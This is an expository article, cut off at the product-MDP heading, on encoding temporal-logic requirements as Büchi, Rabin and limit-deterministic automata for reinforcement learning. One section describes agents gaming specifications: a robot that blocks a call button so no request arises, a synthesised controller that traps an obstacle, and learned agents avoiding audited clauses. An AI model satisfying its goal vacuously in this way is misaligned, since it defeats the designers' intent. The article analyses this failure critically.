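# Büchi and Rabin Automata as Temporal-Logic Constraints on Reinforcement Learning, Compared with Reachability Constraints on Hybrid Automata

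## Temporal logic as a way to say what a learning agent must do

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Some requirements are not naturally expressed as numbers. For example, "visit both stations again and again, and never fall down the stairs" is a condition on the agent's whole history, including the part that has not happened yet. Temporal logic is a formal language for such conditions. Since 2014, researchers have turned its formulas into automata, simple machines that read a history step by step, and used them to reward or restrict learning agents. A separate approach, from control engineering, starts with a model of the physical system and requires that no unsafe state be reachable. The automata in the first approach, such as Büchi and Rabin automata, represent requirements by accepting or rejecting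 infinite histories, whereas the hybrid automata in the second model how the system itself moves, using both differential equations and discrete switches.

### Environments, policies and rewards

The agent's environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and for every state $x$ and action $a$ a probability $p(y \mid x, a)$ that the next state is $y$. This probability does not depend on anything that happened before $x$. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may depend on everything that has happened so far; a policy that depends only on the current state is called positional. Once the policy is fixed, chance determines the run, which is an infinite sequence of states and actions.

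The running example is a robot that moves between two stations, D and P, starting at D. At either station it has two actions. "Fast" takes it to the other station with probability 0.9 and sends it down the stairs, into state S, with probability 0.1. S is absorbing, meaning the robot never leaves it. "Slow" takes the robot to the other station with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it where it was.

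An agent receives one reward per step, $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$, and these are commonly combined in one of two ways. The discounted reward is the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is weighted by about a third. The average reward is the expected reward per step in the long run. If the transition probabilities are known, an optimal policy for either can be computed in polynomial time, but in reinforcement learning the agent does not know them. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) explains that a model-based learner first estimates the probabilities and then solves the estimated MDP, while a model-free learner, of which Q-learning is the standard example, learns which actions are good without estimating the probabilities.

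### Why one number per step fits badly

Suppose a designer pays the robot 1 for each arrival at a station and nothing otherwise. Always going fast then has a value $V$ with $V = 0.9(1 + \gamma V)$, which gives

$$V_{\text{fast}} = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.9\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{slow}} = \frac{0.5}{1 - \gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.95$ slow wins, 10 against 6.2. At $\gamma = 0.8$ fast wins, 3.2 against 2.5, and the best-paid robot ends up at the bottom of the stairs with certainty. The switch comes at $\gamma = 8/9$. That might look like a mere matter of picking a large enough $\gamma$, but the threshold depends on the probabilities, which nobody has told the learner. If "fast" caused a fall only once in a hundred crossings, the threshold would rise to about 0.99, and the designer who chose 0.95 would get the falling robot after all. A fine for falling moves the threshold without removing it. (Paying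 nothing for arrivals and only fining the fall does work here, because this robot has no way to stand still for ever. With a "wait" action, waiting would be just as good as working.)

Jothimurugan (2023), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no discounted reward fixed before the transition probabilities are known captures even "reach the goal eventually" in every environment. The proof uses four states and a choice between two actions. The first action reaches the goal at once with probability slightly below 1 and otherwise ends in a dead state. The second leads to a waiting state, which the agent is unlikely to leave at any given step but eventually leaves for the goal with probability 1. The second action is therefore more likely to reach the goal, but if the wait is long enough, discounting shrinks the reward after it to almost nothing, and the first action has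 the higher expected return. The result holds even if the reward can depend on the whole history, and a similar proof works for "never enter a bad state".

Average reward avoids this problem but has another, because it measures how often the agent succeeds. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to succeed every ten steps with one that has an even chance of either succeeding at every step or never succeeding. The first is clearly better if the requirement is to succeed again and again, but with a reward of 1 per success, its average is 0.1 and the other's is 0.5. Jothimurugan showed that average rewards can capture plain reaching and plain avoiding if the reward has a little memory, but that no single finite-memory scheme reading only the relevant observations captures "infinitely often" in all environments. He left open whether a scheme tailored to each environment's states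 and actions could do so.

Rewards also have a limit that does not depend on infinite behaviour. The "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested it for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and every policy is acceptable except the one that picks the second action in both states. Any Markov reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal makes the fourth optimal too. A Markov reward can still make the three score higher than the fourth by giving the second action a lower reward, so how damaging the result is depends on what one wants from a reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express particular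 classes of task, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

So there is a case for writing the requirement down first, in a language made for histories, and worrying about rewards afterwards.

### Linear temporal logic

Temporal logic and the automata used with it both came from mathematical logic. In the 1960s the logicians Julius Richard Büchi and Michael Rabin studied automata that read infinite sequences, to decide which statements of certain logical theories are true. Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, describes how these automata came to be used in model checking, the automatic search of a system's possible behaviours for violations. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, introduced temporal logic to computer science by proposing it for proving programs correct, particularly parallel programs. Academia Europaea's *Obituary* of Pnueli traces the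 approach to that paper. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, brought temporal logic into reinforcement learning by deriving rewards from the acceptance condition of a Rabin automaton. Hahn and colleagues credit them with the first such work in model-free learning, although the 2014 algorithm also keeps a table of transition frequencies.

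A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is built from atomic propositions, which are facts that are true or false at each step. A labelling function gives the set of propositions that are true in each state of the environment. For the robot, $d$ is true at D, $p$ at P and $s$ on the stairs. The labelling function turns a run into a sequence $w = w_0 w_1 w_2 \ldots$ of sets of propositions, and a formula can refer only to this sequence.

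Every atomic proposition $a$ is a formula. If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are formulas, so are $\neg\varphi$ (not), $\varphi \vee \psi$ (or), $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ (next) and $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ (until). Write $w^i$ for the sequence that remains after dropping the first $i$ elements of $w$. The meaning is then:

- $a$ holds on $w$ if $a$ belongs to $w_0$.
- $\neg\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ does not, and $\varphi \vee \psi$ holds if at least one of the two does.
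- $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ holds on $w$ if $\varphi$ holds on $w^1$.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ holds on $w$ if $\psi$ holds on some $w^i$ and $\varphi$ holds on every $w^j$ with $j < i$.

The other operators are abbreviations. "And" and "implies" are defined from "not" and "or" in the usual way. "Eventually" is $\mathsf{F}\varphi = \text{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, and "always" is $\mathsf{G}\varphi = \neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$. Both include the present moment.

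Five formulas cover most of what follows:

- $\mathsf{G}\neg s$: the robot is never on the stairs.
- $\mathsf{F}d$: the robot is at D at least once.
- $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$: at every moment a visit to D is either happening or still to come, so the robot visits D infinitely often.
- $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}d$: from some moment on, the robot is at D and stays there.
- $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{request} \to \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{grant})$: every request is followed, at once or later, by a grant.

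The order of the operators matters. If the robot always goes slow, $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$ holds with probability 1. But no policy makes $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}d$ hold with probability above 0, because each step carries the robot away from D with probability at least 0.5.

Longer requirements are conjunctions of short ones. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy, and get to the break room at least once. The two-station robot has a similar task, and its formula is

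$$\varphi = \mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d \wedge \mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}p \wedge \mathsf{G}\neg s.$$

### Safety and liveness

The parts of $\varphi$ fail in different ways. A robot that violates $\mathsf{G}\neg s$ does so at a specific step, and nothing afterwards can undo it. No single step violates $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$, so a robot that has stood at P for a million steps has not yet violated it.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this precise in *Defining Liveness*. Let $\Phi$ be a property, meaning a set of infinite sequences. It is a safety property if every infinite sequence outside $\Phi$ has a finite prefix with no continuation in $\Phi$. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence has some continuation in $\Phi$. So $\mathsf{G}\neg s$ is a safety property, and the other four formulas in the list are liveness properties.

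They also proved that every property $\Phi$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let $C$ contain the sequences whose finite beginnings can all be continued to a sequence in $\Phi$. Then $C$ is a safety property. Let $L$ contain every sequence in $\Phi$ and every sequence outside $C$. Then $L$ is a liveness property, because a finite beginning either has a continuation in $\Phi$ or has only continuations outside $C$, and $L$ contains both kinds. The intersection of $C$ and $L$ is $\Phi$. For the robot's formula, $C$ is $\mathsf{G}\neg s$, and the visits to the stations are the liveness part.

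A learner can detect a safety violation in a finite trial, but a finite trial alone can never show that a liveness requirement has been violated, because some continuation would still meet it. Whether a finite trial can show that a liveness requirement has been met depends on the formula. One visit to D is enough to show that $\mathsf{F}d$ holds, but no finite number of visits is enough for $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$.

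### The probability of satisfying a formula

Because runs of an MDP are random, a policy usually determines only how likely a formula is to hold. The satisfaction probability of $\varphi$ under a policy is the probability that a run of that policy produces a sequence of labels on which $\varphi$ holds. An optimal policy maximizes this probability. Current benchmarks such as *SpecRLBench* (2026) also use this definition.

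If the robot always chooses "slow", the chance of failing to cross $n$ times in a row is $0.5^n$, which goes to 0. With probability 1, then, every crossing eventually succeeds and the robot crosses infinitely often, so the satisfaction probability is 1. A run on which the robot never leaves D exists, but it has probability 0. If the robot always chooses "fast", the chance of surviving $n$ crossings is $0.9^n$, which also goes to 0, so the satisfaction probability is 0, even though the robot makes nine successful crossings on average before it falls. A policy that makes $k$ fast crossings and then always chooses "slow" has satisfaction probability $0.9^k$, which is 0.9 for one fast crossing, about 0.35 for ten and about 0.005 for fifty. This policy is not positional, because the robot has to count its crossings.

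Over an infinite horizon, even a robot that goes fast on only one crossing in a thousand satisfies $\varphi$ with probability 0 if it keeps doing so forever. A slow crossing takes two steps on average and a fast one takes one, but $\varphi$ does not depend on how long a crossing takes.

In this environment, the clause $\mathsf{G}\neg s$ changes none of these probabilities, because S is absorbing and a robot that falls also stops visiting the stations. However, the clause makes the fall itself a violation at a specific time step, which a safety mechanism can act on.

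### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

The request formula $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{request} \to \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{grant})$ has a weakness that later steps cannot remove. It holds on any history without a request, even if no grant ever occurs, because the implication $\mathit{request} \to \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{grant}$ is true whenever its premise is false. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, describe this as vacuous satisfaction and call it a serious problem in practice, because it misleads users of model checkers into thinking a system is correct.

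The problem is worse when the agent can influence whether requests occur. Suppose a robot can either answer a call button, with a 5% risk of leaving some call unanswered forever, or park in front of the button so that nobody can reach it. The first policy has satisfaction probability 0.95 and the second has 1, so a learner that maximises satisfaction probability perfectly will park.

Something very similar has happened in automatic controller synthesis, where a program computes the controller from the formula. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot in a maze of six cells that must visit two corners infinitely often, on the assumption that a moving obstacle visits two other corners infinitely often. The synthesis tool slugs returned a controller that drives the robot into one of the obstacle's corners and keeps it there forever.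 This makes the assumption false, so the formula is satisfied even though the robot doesn't do its task. The paper proposes requiring that the obstacle always have some way of fulfilling the assumption. This requirement concerns which futures remain possible, so no condition on single histories can express it, whether in LTL or as an automaton on infinite sequences.

Learned policies show the pattern too. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) trained agents on FrozenLake, a small grid world, with a formula that required reaching a goal, avoiding holes, and visiting a reset square after any visit to an activation square. (Episodes there are finite, so the logic is a finite-history version of LTL.) He tested whether the reset clause mattered on a successful run by checking whether the run would still satisfy the formula if resetting were impossible. Although an equally good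 route passed through the activation square, agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula left the reset clause idle more often than comparable policies did, by 0.237 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 50 training runs. Agents with a more gradual reward scored 0.165 below comparable policies on the same measure. In a taxi task, every agent avoided the situation that would have triggered the audited clause. These environments are tiny, and the evidence for a difference between reward schemes comes only from FrozenLake. Avoidance is also sometimes sensible, since the same formula covers both staying off a square that creates a chore and keeping customers away from the call button, and only the second is a fault.

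Even when nobody blocks anything, the request formula may not express what the designer meant. It holds even if a single grant answers two requests, and however late the grant comes. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) uses it as the common baseline for six different requirements. A stricter formula such as $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{request} \to \mathsf{X}\,\mathit{grant})$ requires the grant at the next step.

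An automaton built correctly from a formula accepts exactly the histories that satisfy the formula, including the one with the blocked button. The formula itself therefore has to change, which is not always easy. Adding $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{request}$ lowers the parked robot's satisfaction probability to 0, but it does the same to a robot that leaves the button clear in a building where people have stopped calling.

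## Turning a formula into a Büchi or Rabin automaton

An LTL formula is a condition on an infinite history, but an agent has to choose each action after seeing only a finite part of that history. An automaton built from the formula reads the history one step at a time, and its state records whatever about the past still affects whether the formula is satisfied.

### Automata on infinite words

An automaton has a finite set $Q$ of states, an initial state $q_0$, an alphabet $\Sigma$ and a set of transitions $(q, \sigma, q')$, each leading from $q$ to $q'$ on the letter $\sigma$. Here a letter is a set of atomic propositions, so the robot's sequence of labels is an infinite word. The symbols $d$, $p$ and $s$ also stand for the letters $\{d\}$, $\{p\}$ and $\{s\}$. A run on a word is an infinite sequence of transitions that starts in $q_0$ and matches the word letter by letter. A deterministic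 automaton has exactly one transition for each state and letter, so every word has exactly one run. A nondeterministic automaton may have several transitions or none, and it accepts a word if at least one run is accepting.

An automaton on finite words accepts or rejects according to its last state. An infinite run has no last state, so acceptance depends on $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)$, the set of transitions that the run $\rho$ takes infinitely often. The main types of automaton differ only in what they require of this set:

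- Büchi, with a set $F$ of accepting transitions: $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho) \cap F \neq \emptyset$.
- Generalised Büchi, with sets $F_1, \ldots, F_k$: $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho) \cap F_i \neq \emptyset$ for every $i$.
- Co-Büchi, with a set $F$ of transitions that must eventually stop: $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho) \cap F = \emptyset$.
- Rabin, with pairs $(B_1, G_1), \ldots, (B_k, G_k)$: for at least one $i$, $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho) \cap B_i = \emptyset$ and $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho) \cap G_i \neq \emptyset$.
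- Streett, with pairs of the same form: for every $i$, $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho) \cap B_i \neq \emptyset$ or $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho) \cap G_i = \emptyset$.
- Parity, with a number $c(t)$ on every transition $t$: $\min\{c(t) : t \in \mathrm{Inf}(\rho)\}$ is even.

The Streett condition is the negation of the Rabin condition. It suits fairness requirements. For example, if $G_1$ contains the requests and $B_1$ the grants, it requires infinitely many grants whenever there are infinitely many requests. *From Muller to Parity and Rabin Automata* (2023) explains how several of the conditions are special cases of others. A Büchi condition is a parity condition with 0 on the accepting transitions and 1 on the rest. A parity condition is a Rabin condition in which $G_i$ contains the transitions numbered $2i$ and $B_i$ contains the transitions with smaller numbers.

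*History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) traces these automata to independent inventions by Büchi in 1962 and David Muller in 1963. Muller's automata list the permitted values of $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)$, so they can express every condition above. Nondeterministic Büchi automata can still express everything that Muller's can, and the properties they express are called omega-regular. These include every LTL property and others besides. For example, a two-state automaton can check that $p$ holds at every even-numbered step, whatever happens at the odd ones, but no LTL formula can express this.

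### One translation, step by step

Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, give a translation whose states are themselves formulas. Its main tool is a function $\mathit{af}(\varphi, \sigma)$, read "$\varphi$ after $\sigma$", which gives the formula that the rest of the word must satisfy once the letter $\sigma$ has gone by. For a proposition $a$, it is true if $a \in \sigma$ and false otherwise, and the reverse for $\neg a$. It passes through "and" and "or" unchanged. For the temporal operators,

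$$\begin{aligned}
\mathit{af}(\mathsf{X}\varphi, \sigma) &= \varphi \\
\mathit{af}(\mathsf{F}\varphi, \sigma) &= \mathit{af}(\varphi, \sigma) \vee \mathsf{F}\varphi \\
\mathit{af}(\mathsf{G}\varphi, \sigma) &= \mathit{af}(\varphi, \sigma) \wedge \mathsf{G}\varphi \\
\mathit{af}(\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi, \sigma) &= \mathit{af}(\psi, \sigma) \vee (\mathit{af}(\varphi, \sigma) \wedge \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi).
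\end{aligned}$$

Take the robot's formula, $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d \wedge \mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}p \wedge \mathsf{G}\neg s$. The first step merges the two recurring goals into one, because $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d \wedge \mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}p$ is equivalent to $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}(d \wedge \mathsf{F}p)$. Write $\psi$ for $d \wedge \mathsf{F}p$. The automaton starts in the state $\mathsf{F}\psi$ and works towards the state "true". Whenever it gets there, it uses the next letter to start again at $\mathsf{F}\psi$. Ignoring the stairs for a moment, the rules give:

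- From $\mathsf{F}\psi$, the letter $p$ leads back to $\mathsf{F}\psi$, because $d$ is false.
- From $\mathsf{F}\psi$, the letter $d$ gives $\mathsf{F}p \vee \mathsf{F}\psi$. The translation turns an "or" into a choice, so there are two transitions, one to $\mathsf{F}p$ and one to $\mathsf{F}\psi$.
- From $\mathsf{F}p$, the letter $d$ leads back to $\mathsf{F}p$, and the letter $p$ leads to "true".

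The clause $\mathsf{G}\neg s$ remains unchanged in every state while $s$ is absent. When $s$ holds, the clause becomes false and the run has no transition to take. A run is accepting if it visits "true" infinitely often.

Splitting every "or" this way makes each state a conjunction of subformulas, so a formula with $n$ subformulas gives at most $2^n$ states.

The rules alone are not enough when an F or U is nested inside a G in a more complicated way, because they do not distinguish an obligation that will be met from one that stays pending forever. Esparza and colleagues handle this by guessing which F- and U-subformulas hold infinitely often and which G-subformulas hold from some moment on. The automaton then checks the guesses. Take the request formula $\mathsf{G}(\neg\mathit{request} \vee \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{grant})$. If grants go on forever, every request has a later grant, and the automaton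 needs to check only $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{grant}$. If grants stop, the automaton checks $\mathsf{G}\neg\mathit{request}$ from some moment when no request is pending. The second case includes the robot parked in front of the call button. A formula of length $n$ has at most $2^n$ combinations of guesses, each with an automaton of $2^{O(n)}$ states, so the total is still $2^{O(n)}$ states.

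### The automaton of the two-station robot

The choice in the robot's automaton is unnecessary. On reading $d$, nothing is lost by always moving to $\mathsf{F}p$, since a robot that will visit D and then P will certainly visit P. Removing the other transition makes the automaton deterministic. The state "true" can go as well if the transition that used to lead there returns straight to the start and counts as accepting. With an explicit trap for the stairs, the result has three states:

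| State | on $d$ | on $p$ | on $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait for $d$ | wait for $p$ | wait for $d$ | trap |
| wait for $p$ | wait for $p$ | wait for $d$ (accepting) | trap |
| trap | trap | trap | trap |

Suppose the robot goes slow and produces the labels $d, d, p, p, d, p$. The automaton moves to "wait for $p$" on the first letter and stays there on the second. The third letter triggers an accepting transition, the fourth changes nothing, the fifth leads to "wait for $p$" again, and the sixth triggers a second accepting transition. The run takes one accepting transition per round trip, however long the robot stays at a station. If the robot falls, the automaton enters the trap and takes no more accepting transitions.

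### A formula that no deterministic Büchi automaton can express

Suppose the robot should eventually park at P, written as $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$. (The robot as defined cannot do this, but the formula is ordinary.) No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the words that satisfy $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$.

Suppose one did. It accepts $ppp\ldots$, so it takes an accepting transition within some finite number $k_1$ of letters. The word that begins with $k_1$ letters $p$, then has one $d$, and then has $p$ forever also satisfies $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$. Because the automaton is deterministic, its run on this word begins exactly as before, and it must take another accepting transition within some number $k_2$ of letters after the $d$. Put in a second $d$ there and repeat the argument. Continuing forever gives the word

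$$p^{k_1}\, d\, p^{k_2}\, d\, p^{k_3}\, d \ldots$$

on which the automaton takes infinitely many accepting transitions. So it accepts a word on which the robot leaves P infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

A Rabin automaton for $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$ needs only one state and one pair. The loop on letters with $p$ belongs to $G$, and the loop on all other letters belongs to $B$. The run is accepting exactly when the robot is away from P at only finitely many steps. A Rabin condition can require something to happen only finitely often, while a Büchi condition can only require something to happen infinitely often.

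A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can also express $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$. It has a state "wait", with a loop on every letter, and a state "committed", with an accepting loop on letters with $p$ and a transition to a trap on all others. An $\varepsilon$-transition, which reads no letter, leads from "wait" to "committed" and represents a guess that $p$ will hold from now on. On the word $p\,d\,p\,p\,p\ldots$, a run that takes this transition before the $d$ ends in the trap, and a run that takes it at any time after the $d$ is accepting. This automaton is limit-deterministic, meaning that all its accepting transitions lie in a deterministic part that no run can leave.

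### Determinisation and its cost

The usual way to remove guesses from an automaton on finite words is to track the set of states its runs could currently be in. For infinite words, these sets don't hold enough information. In the automaton for $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$, "wait" and "committed" are both possible at every moment, whatever the word, because a new run can jump to "committed" just as an old one enters the trap. The sets therefore don't show whether any single run stays in "committed" forever.

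Safra's 1988 construction solves this by organising the sets into a tree whose separate nodes follow groups of runs that have already taken an accepting transition. A node that disappears contributes to a set $B$, and a node whose runs have all made further progress contributes to a set $G$. The automaton accepts a word if some node eventually stops disappearing and makes progress infinitely often, which is a Rabin condition with one pair per node. *Determinization of Büchi Automata* (2019) reports that the construction turns a Büchi automaton with $N$ states into a Rabin automaton with $2^{O(N \log N)}$ states and $O(N)$ acceptance sets, and that the trees are awkward to implement.

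Later work by Piterman and Schewe reduced the number of states to $o((1.65N)^N)$, which grows more slowly than $(1.65N)^N$. At $N = 10$, that expression is about $1.5 \times 10^{12}$, while there are only 1,024 sets of states. There is little room for improvement. *Transition-based vs stated-based acceptance for automata over infinite words* (2025) recounts a result by Colcombet and Zdanowski that, for some Büchi automata, the smallest deterministic Rabin automaton with acceptance on transitions has exactly as many states as the construction produces. Reducing the number of states also increases the number of Rabin pairs, which *Buchi Determinization Made Tighter* (2014) gives as $2^{\lceil (N-1)/2 \rceil}$.

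An LTL formula of length $n$ can need a Büchi automaton with $2^{O(n)}$ states, so determinising it gives a doubly exponential bound of $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states. Esparza and colleagues reach the same bound without Safra's trees by letting a state be any combination of subformulas under "and" and "or", rather than only a conjunction. With five subformulas, there are at most 32 conjunctions, but the bound on the number of combinations is $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion, though most formulas produce far fewer.

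### Guessing once

Sickert, Esparza and colleagues (2016), in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, construct an automaton that confines all guessing to a single jump from its initial part to its accepting part. The initial part is deterministic and only tracks the formula that the rest of the word must satisfy, using the function $\mathit{af}$. At any moment, the automaton can take an $\varepsilon$-transition to the accepting part. Each such transition corresponds to a set of G-subformulas guessed to be true from then on. In the current formula, the construction replaces the subformulas in this set with "true" and every other G-subformula with "false", which leaves a G-free formula that is easy to check.

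The accepting part also has to check the guess. For each guessed $\mathsf{G}\psi$, it runs a monitor, which must confirm that $\psi$ holds at every later step. The monitor's state is a pair of formulas, the current obligation and a postponed one. For the request formula, an unanswered request becomes the current obligation, and any obligation that arises in the meantime is postponed. When a grant meets the current obligation, the monitor takes an accepting transition and the postponed obligation becomes current. If the monitor takes accepting transitions infinitely often, no obligation stays open forever. Three states are enough here. For $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$, the construction gives the "wait" and "committed" automaton above once the paper's simplifications have merged equivalent states.

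In the worst case, a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton is no smaller than a Rabin automaton. Sickert and colleagues prove an upper bound of order $2^{2^{n + \log n + \log\log n}}$ states and give formulas of size $O(n^2)$ that need at least $2^{2^n}$ states. These formulas describe an endless series of blocks, each of which lists some $n$-bit words and then repeats one of them. To check the repeat, the deterministic part of the automaton has to record which of the $2^n$ possible words were listed, and there are $2^{2^n}$ possible sets of words. Guessing once at the start doesn't help, because the blocks continue forever.

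Limit-deterministic automata avoid the double-exponential blow-up of Rabin automata for some LTL formulas, but not for all. For one fragment of LTL, they need only a single exponential while Rabin automata still need a double one, and Kini and Viswanathan give a translation that is efficient for a larger fragment. These results are a better argument for limit-deterministic automata than the common claim that they avoid the blow-up in general. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), for example, cites the blow-up as a reason for preferring them.

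Measurements by Sickert and colleagues show that an automaton's size can depend heavily on the formula and the tool. For a conjunction of two fairness constraints of the form $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}a \vee \mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}b$, their construction produced an automaton with 5 states. Rabinizer, which builds a Rabin automaton directly from the formula, produced 13 states, and ltl2dstar, which builds one by determinisation, produced 4,385. With three constraints, their construction produced 9 states and Rabinizer 198, while ltl2dstar exceeded its limit of five minutes or 4 GB of memory. But on one formula with light nesting, ltl2dstar produced only 7 states and their construction 19. Over a collection of 359 formulas, their construction and Rabinizer had similar totals of 9,518 and 10,616 states, with two failures each.

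### Which guesses are safe when the future is random

A nondeterministic automaton accepts a word if some run on it is accepting, and picking that run may require knowing the whole word in advance. An agent in an MDP can't know the whole word in advance because the MDP's transitions are random. If it has to choose the automaton's transitions as it goes, it may follow a rejecting run on a word that satisfies the formula.

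*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example, an automaton that accepts every word over the letters $a$ and $b$ but has to guess each letter before reading it. If a fair coin produces the letters, the chance of guessing the first $n$ correctly is $2^{-n}$. So the agent's chance of producing an accepting run is 0, even though the satisfaction probability is 1.

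Automata that are good for MDPs avoid this problem, and their definition compares two probabilities. For an MDP $\mathcal{M}$ and an automaton $\mathcal{A}$, let $P_{\text{sem}}$ be the highest probability, over all policies, that $\mathcal{A}$ accepts the word $\mathcal{M}$ produces. Let $P_{\text{syn}}$ be the highest probability of an accepting run when the agent picks both its own actions and the automaton's transitions step by step. Since accepting runs exist only on accepted words, $P_{\text{syn}} \le P_{\text{sem}}$. The automaton is good for MDPs if the two are equal in every finite MDP. Deterministic automata always meet this condition because they never offer a choice of transitions.

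Limit-determinism does not guarantee that $P_{\text{syn}} = P_{\text{sem}}$. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) describes an automaton that guesses only once, while reading the first letter $a$, whether the rest of the word is all $a$ or all $b$. In the paper's example, the continuation is determined at random after the guess. Every word that can occur satisfies the property, so $P_{\text{sem}} = 1$, but the better guess is right with probability 2/3, so $P_{\text{syn}} = 2/3$.

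The automaton of Sickert and colleagues is safe to use because the agent can wait before it jumps. Under a policy with finite memory, a run in a finite MDP reaches, with probability 1, a set of situations that it never leaves and in which it visits every member infinitely often. Inside such a set, a formula $\mathsf{G}\psi$ holds with probability either 1 or 0, because if $\psi$ had any chance of failing after some situation, that situation would recur until $\psi$ failed. An agent that jumps after reaching such a set can therefore make the right guess with probability 1. Waiting until then loses no information, because the initial part keeps an exact record of what remains to be satisfied.

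This argument assumes that the agent knows when it has arrived and which guess is right. A learner must find this out by trial and error, which is harder when the automaton offers many wrong jumps. Hahn and colleagues note that limit-deterministic automata built from a Büchi automaton can offer exponentially many such jumps. They propose "slim" automata, which are good for MDPs, have at most two transitions for any state and letter, and need at most $3^N$ states for a Büchi automaton with $N$ states. Their experiments suggest that it also helps learning if the automaton lets the agent correct a bad guess later.

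Schewe and colleagues proved that checking whether an automaton is good for MDPs is PSPACE-hard, and gave an exponential-time algorithm for it. They also proved that some Büchi automata with about $n$ states have no good-for-MDPs equivalent with fewer than $2^n$ states, so the $3^N$ of the slim construction cannot be reduced much below exponential. Good-for-games Büchi automata, a stricter class whose guesses must also work against an opponent who picks the letters to do harm, cannot express $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$.

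### Sizes and tools

The table lists the worst-case number of states for each type of automaton, built either from an LTL formula of length $n$ or from a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with $N$ states.

| Type | Every omega-regular property? | Deterministic? | From a formula | From a Büchi automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic Büchi | yes | no | $2^{O(n)}$ | $N$ |
| Deterministic Büchi | no, not $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$ | yes | $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ if one exists | $2^{O(N \log N)}$ if one exists |
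| Deterministic co-Büchi | no, not $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}p$ | yes | $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ if one exists | $2^{O(N \log N)}$ if one exists |
| Deterministic Rabin | yes | yes | $2^{2^{O(n)}}$, with up to $2^n$ pairs | $o((1.65N)^N)$ |
| Deterministic parity or Streett | yes | yes | $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ | $2^{O(N \log N)}$ |
| Limit-deterministic Büchi | yes | after the last guess | $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ | at most $2^N + 3^N$ |
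| Slim Büchi, good for MDPs | yes | no, but at most two choices | $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ | at most $3^N$ |

Recent work in reinforcement learning mostly uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, partly because they are smaller and partly because a Büchi condition is easier to turn into rewards. *PlatoLTL* (2026), for example, uses them to train one agent for many formulas. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) illustrates the method with an automaton for $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}a \wedge \mathsf{G}\neg c$, the parking task with a forbidden event added.

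Software tools can build these automata automatically. Spot, a C++ library with command-line tools and a Python interface, translates LTL into generalised Büchi automata with acceptance on transitions, and can then determinise or reduce them or change their acceptance condition. It is actively developed, with a release in April 2026 and newer versions since. Owl, a Java library last released in October 2021, produces limit-deterministic Büchi automata as well as deterministic Rabin and parity automata. Like Spot, it puts acceptance on transitions, unless the user asks for acceptance on states. Rabinizer builds deterministic Rabin automata directly from the formula, by default in a generalised form in which each pair has several sets to visit infinitely often. Because these tools produce different types of automata, their output may need conversion before a particular learning algorithm can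 use it.

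## Combining the automaton with the environment

The environment produces labels and the automaton reads them, so the two can be combined into a larger MDP, called the product MDP. Each of its states records the agent's state in the environment and the automaton's current state, which determines which labels will advance the automaton.

### The product MDP

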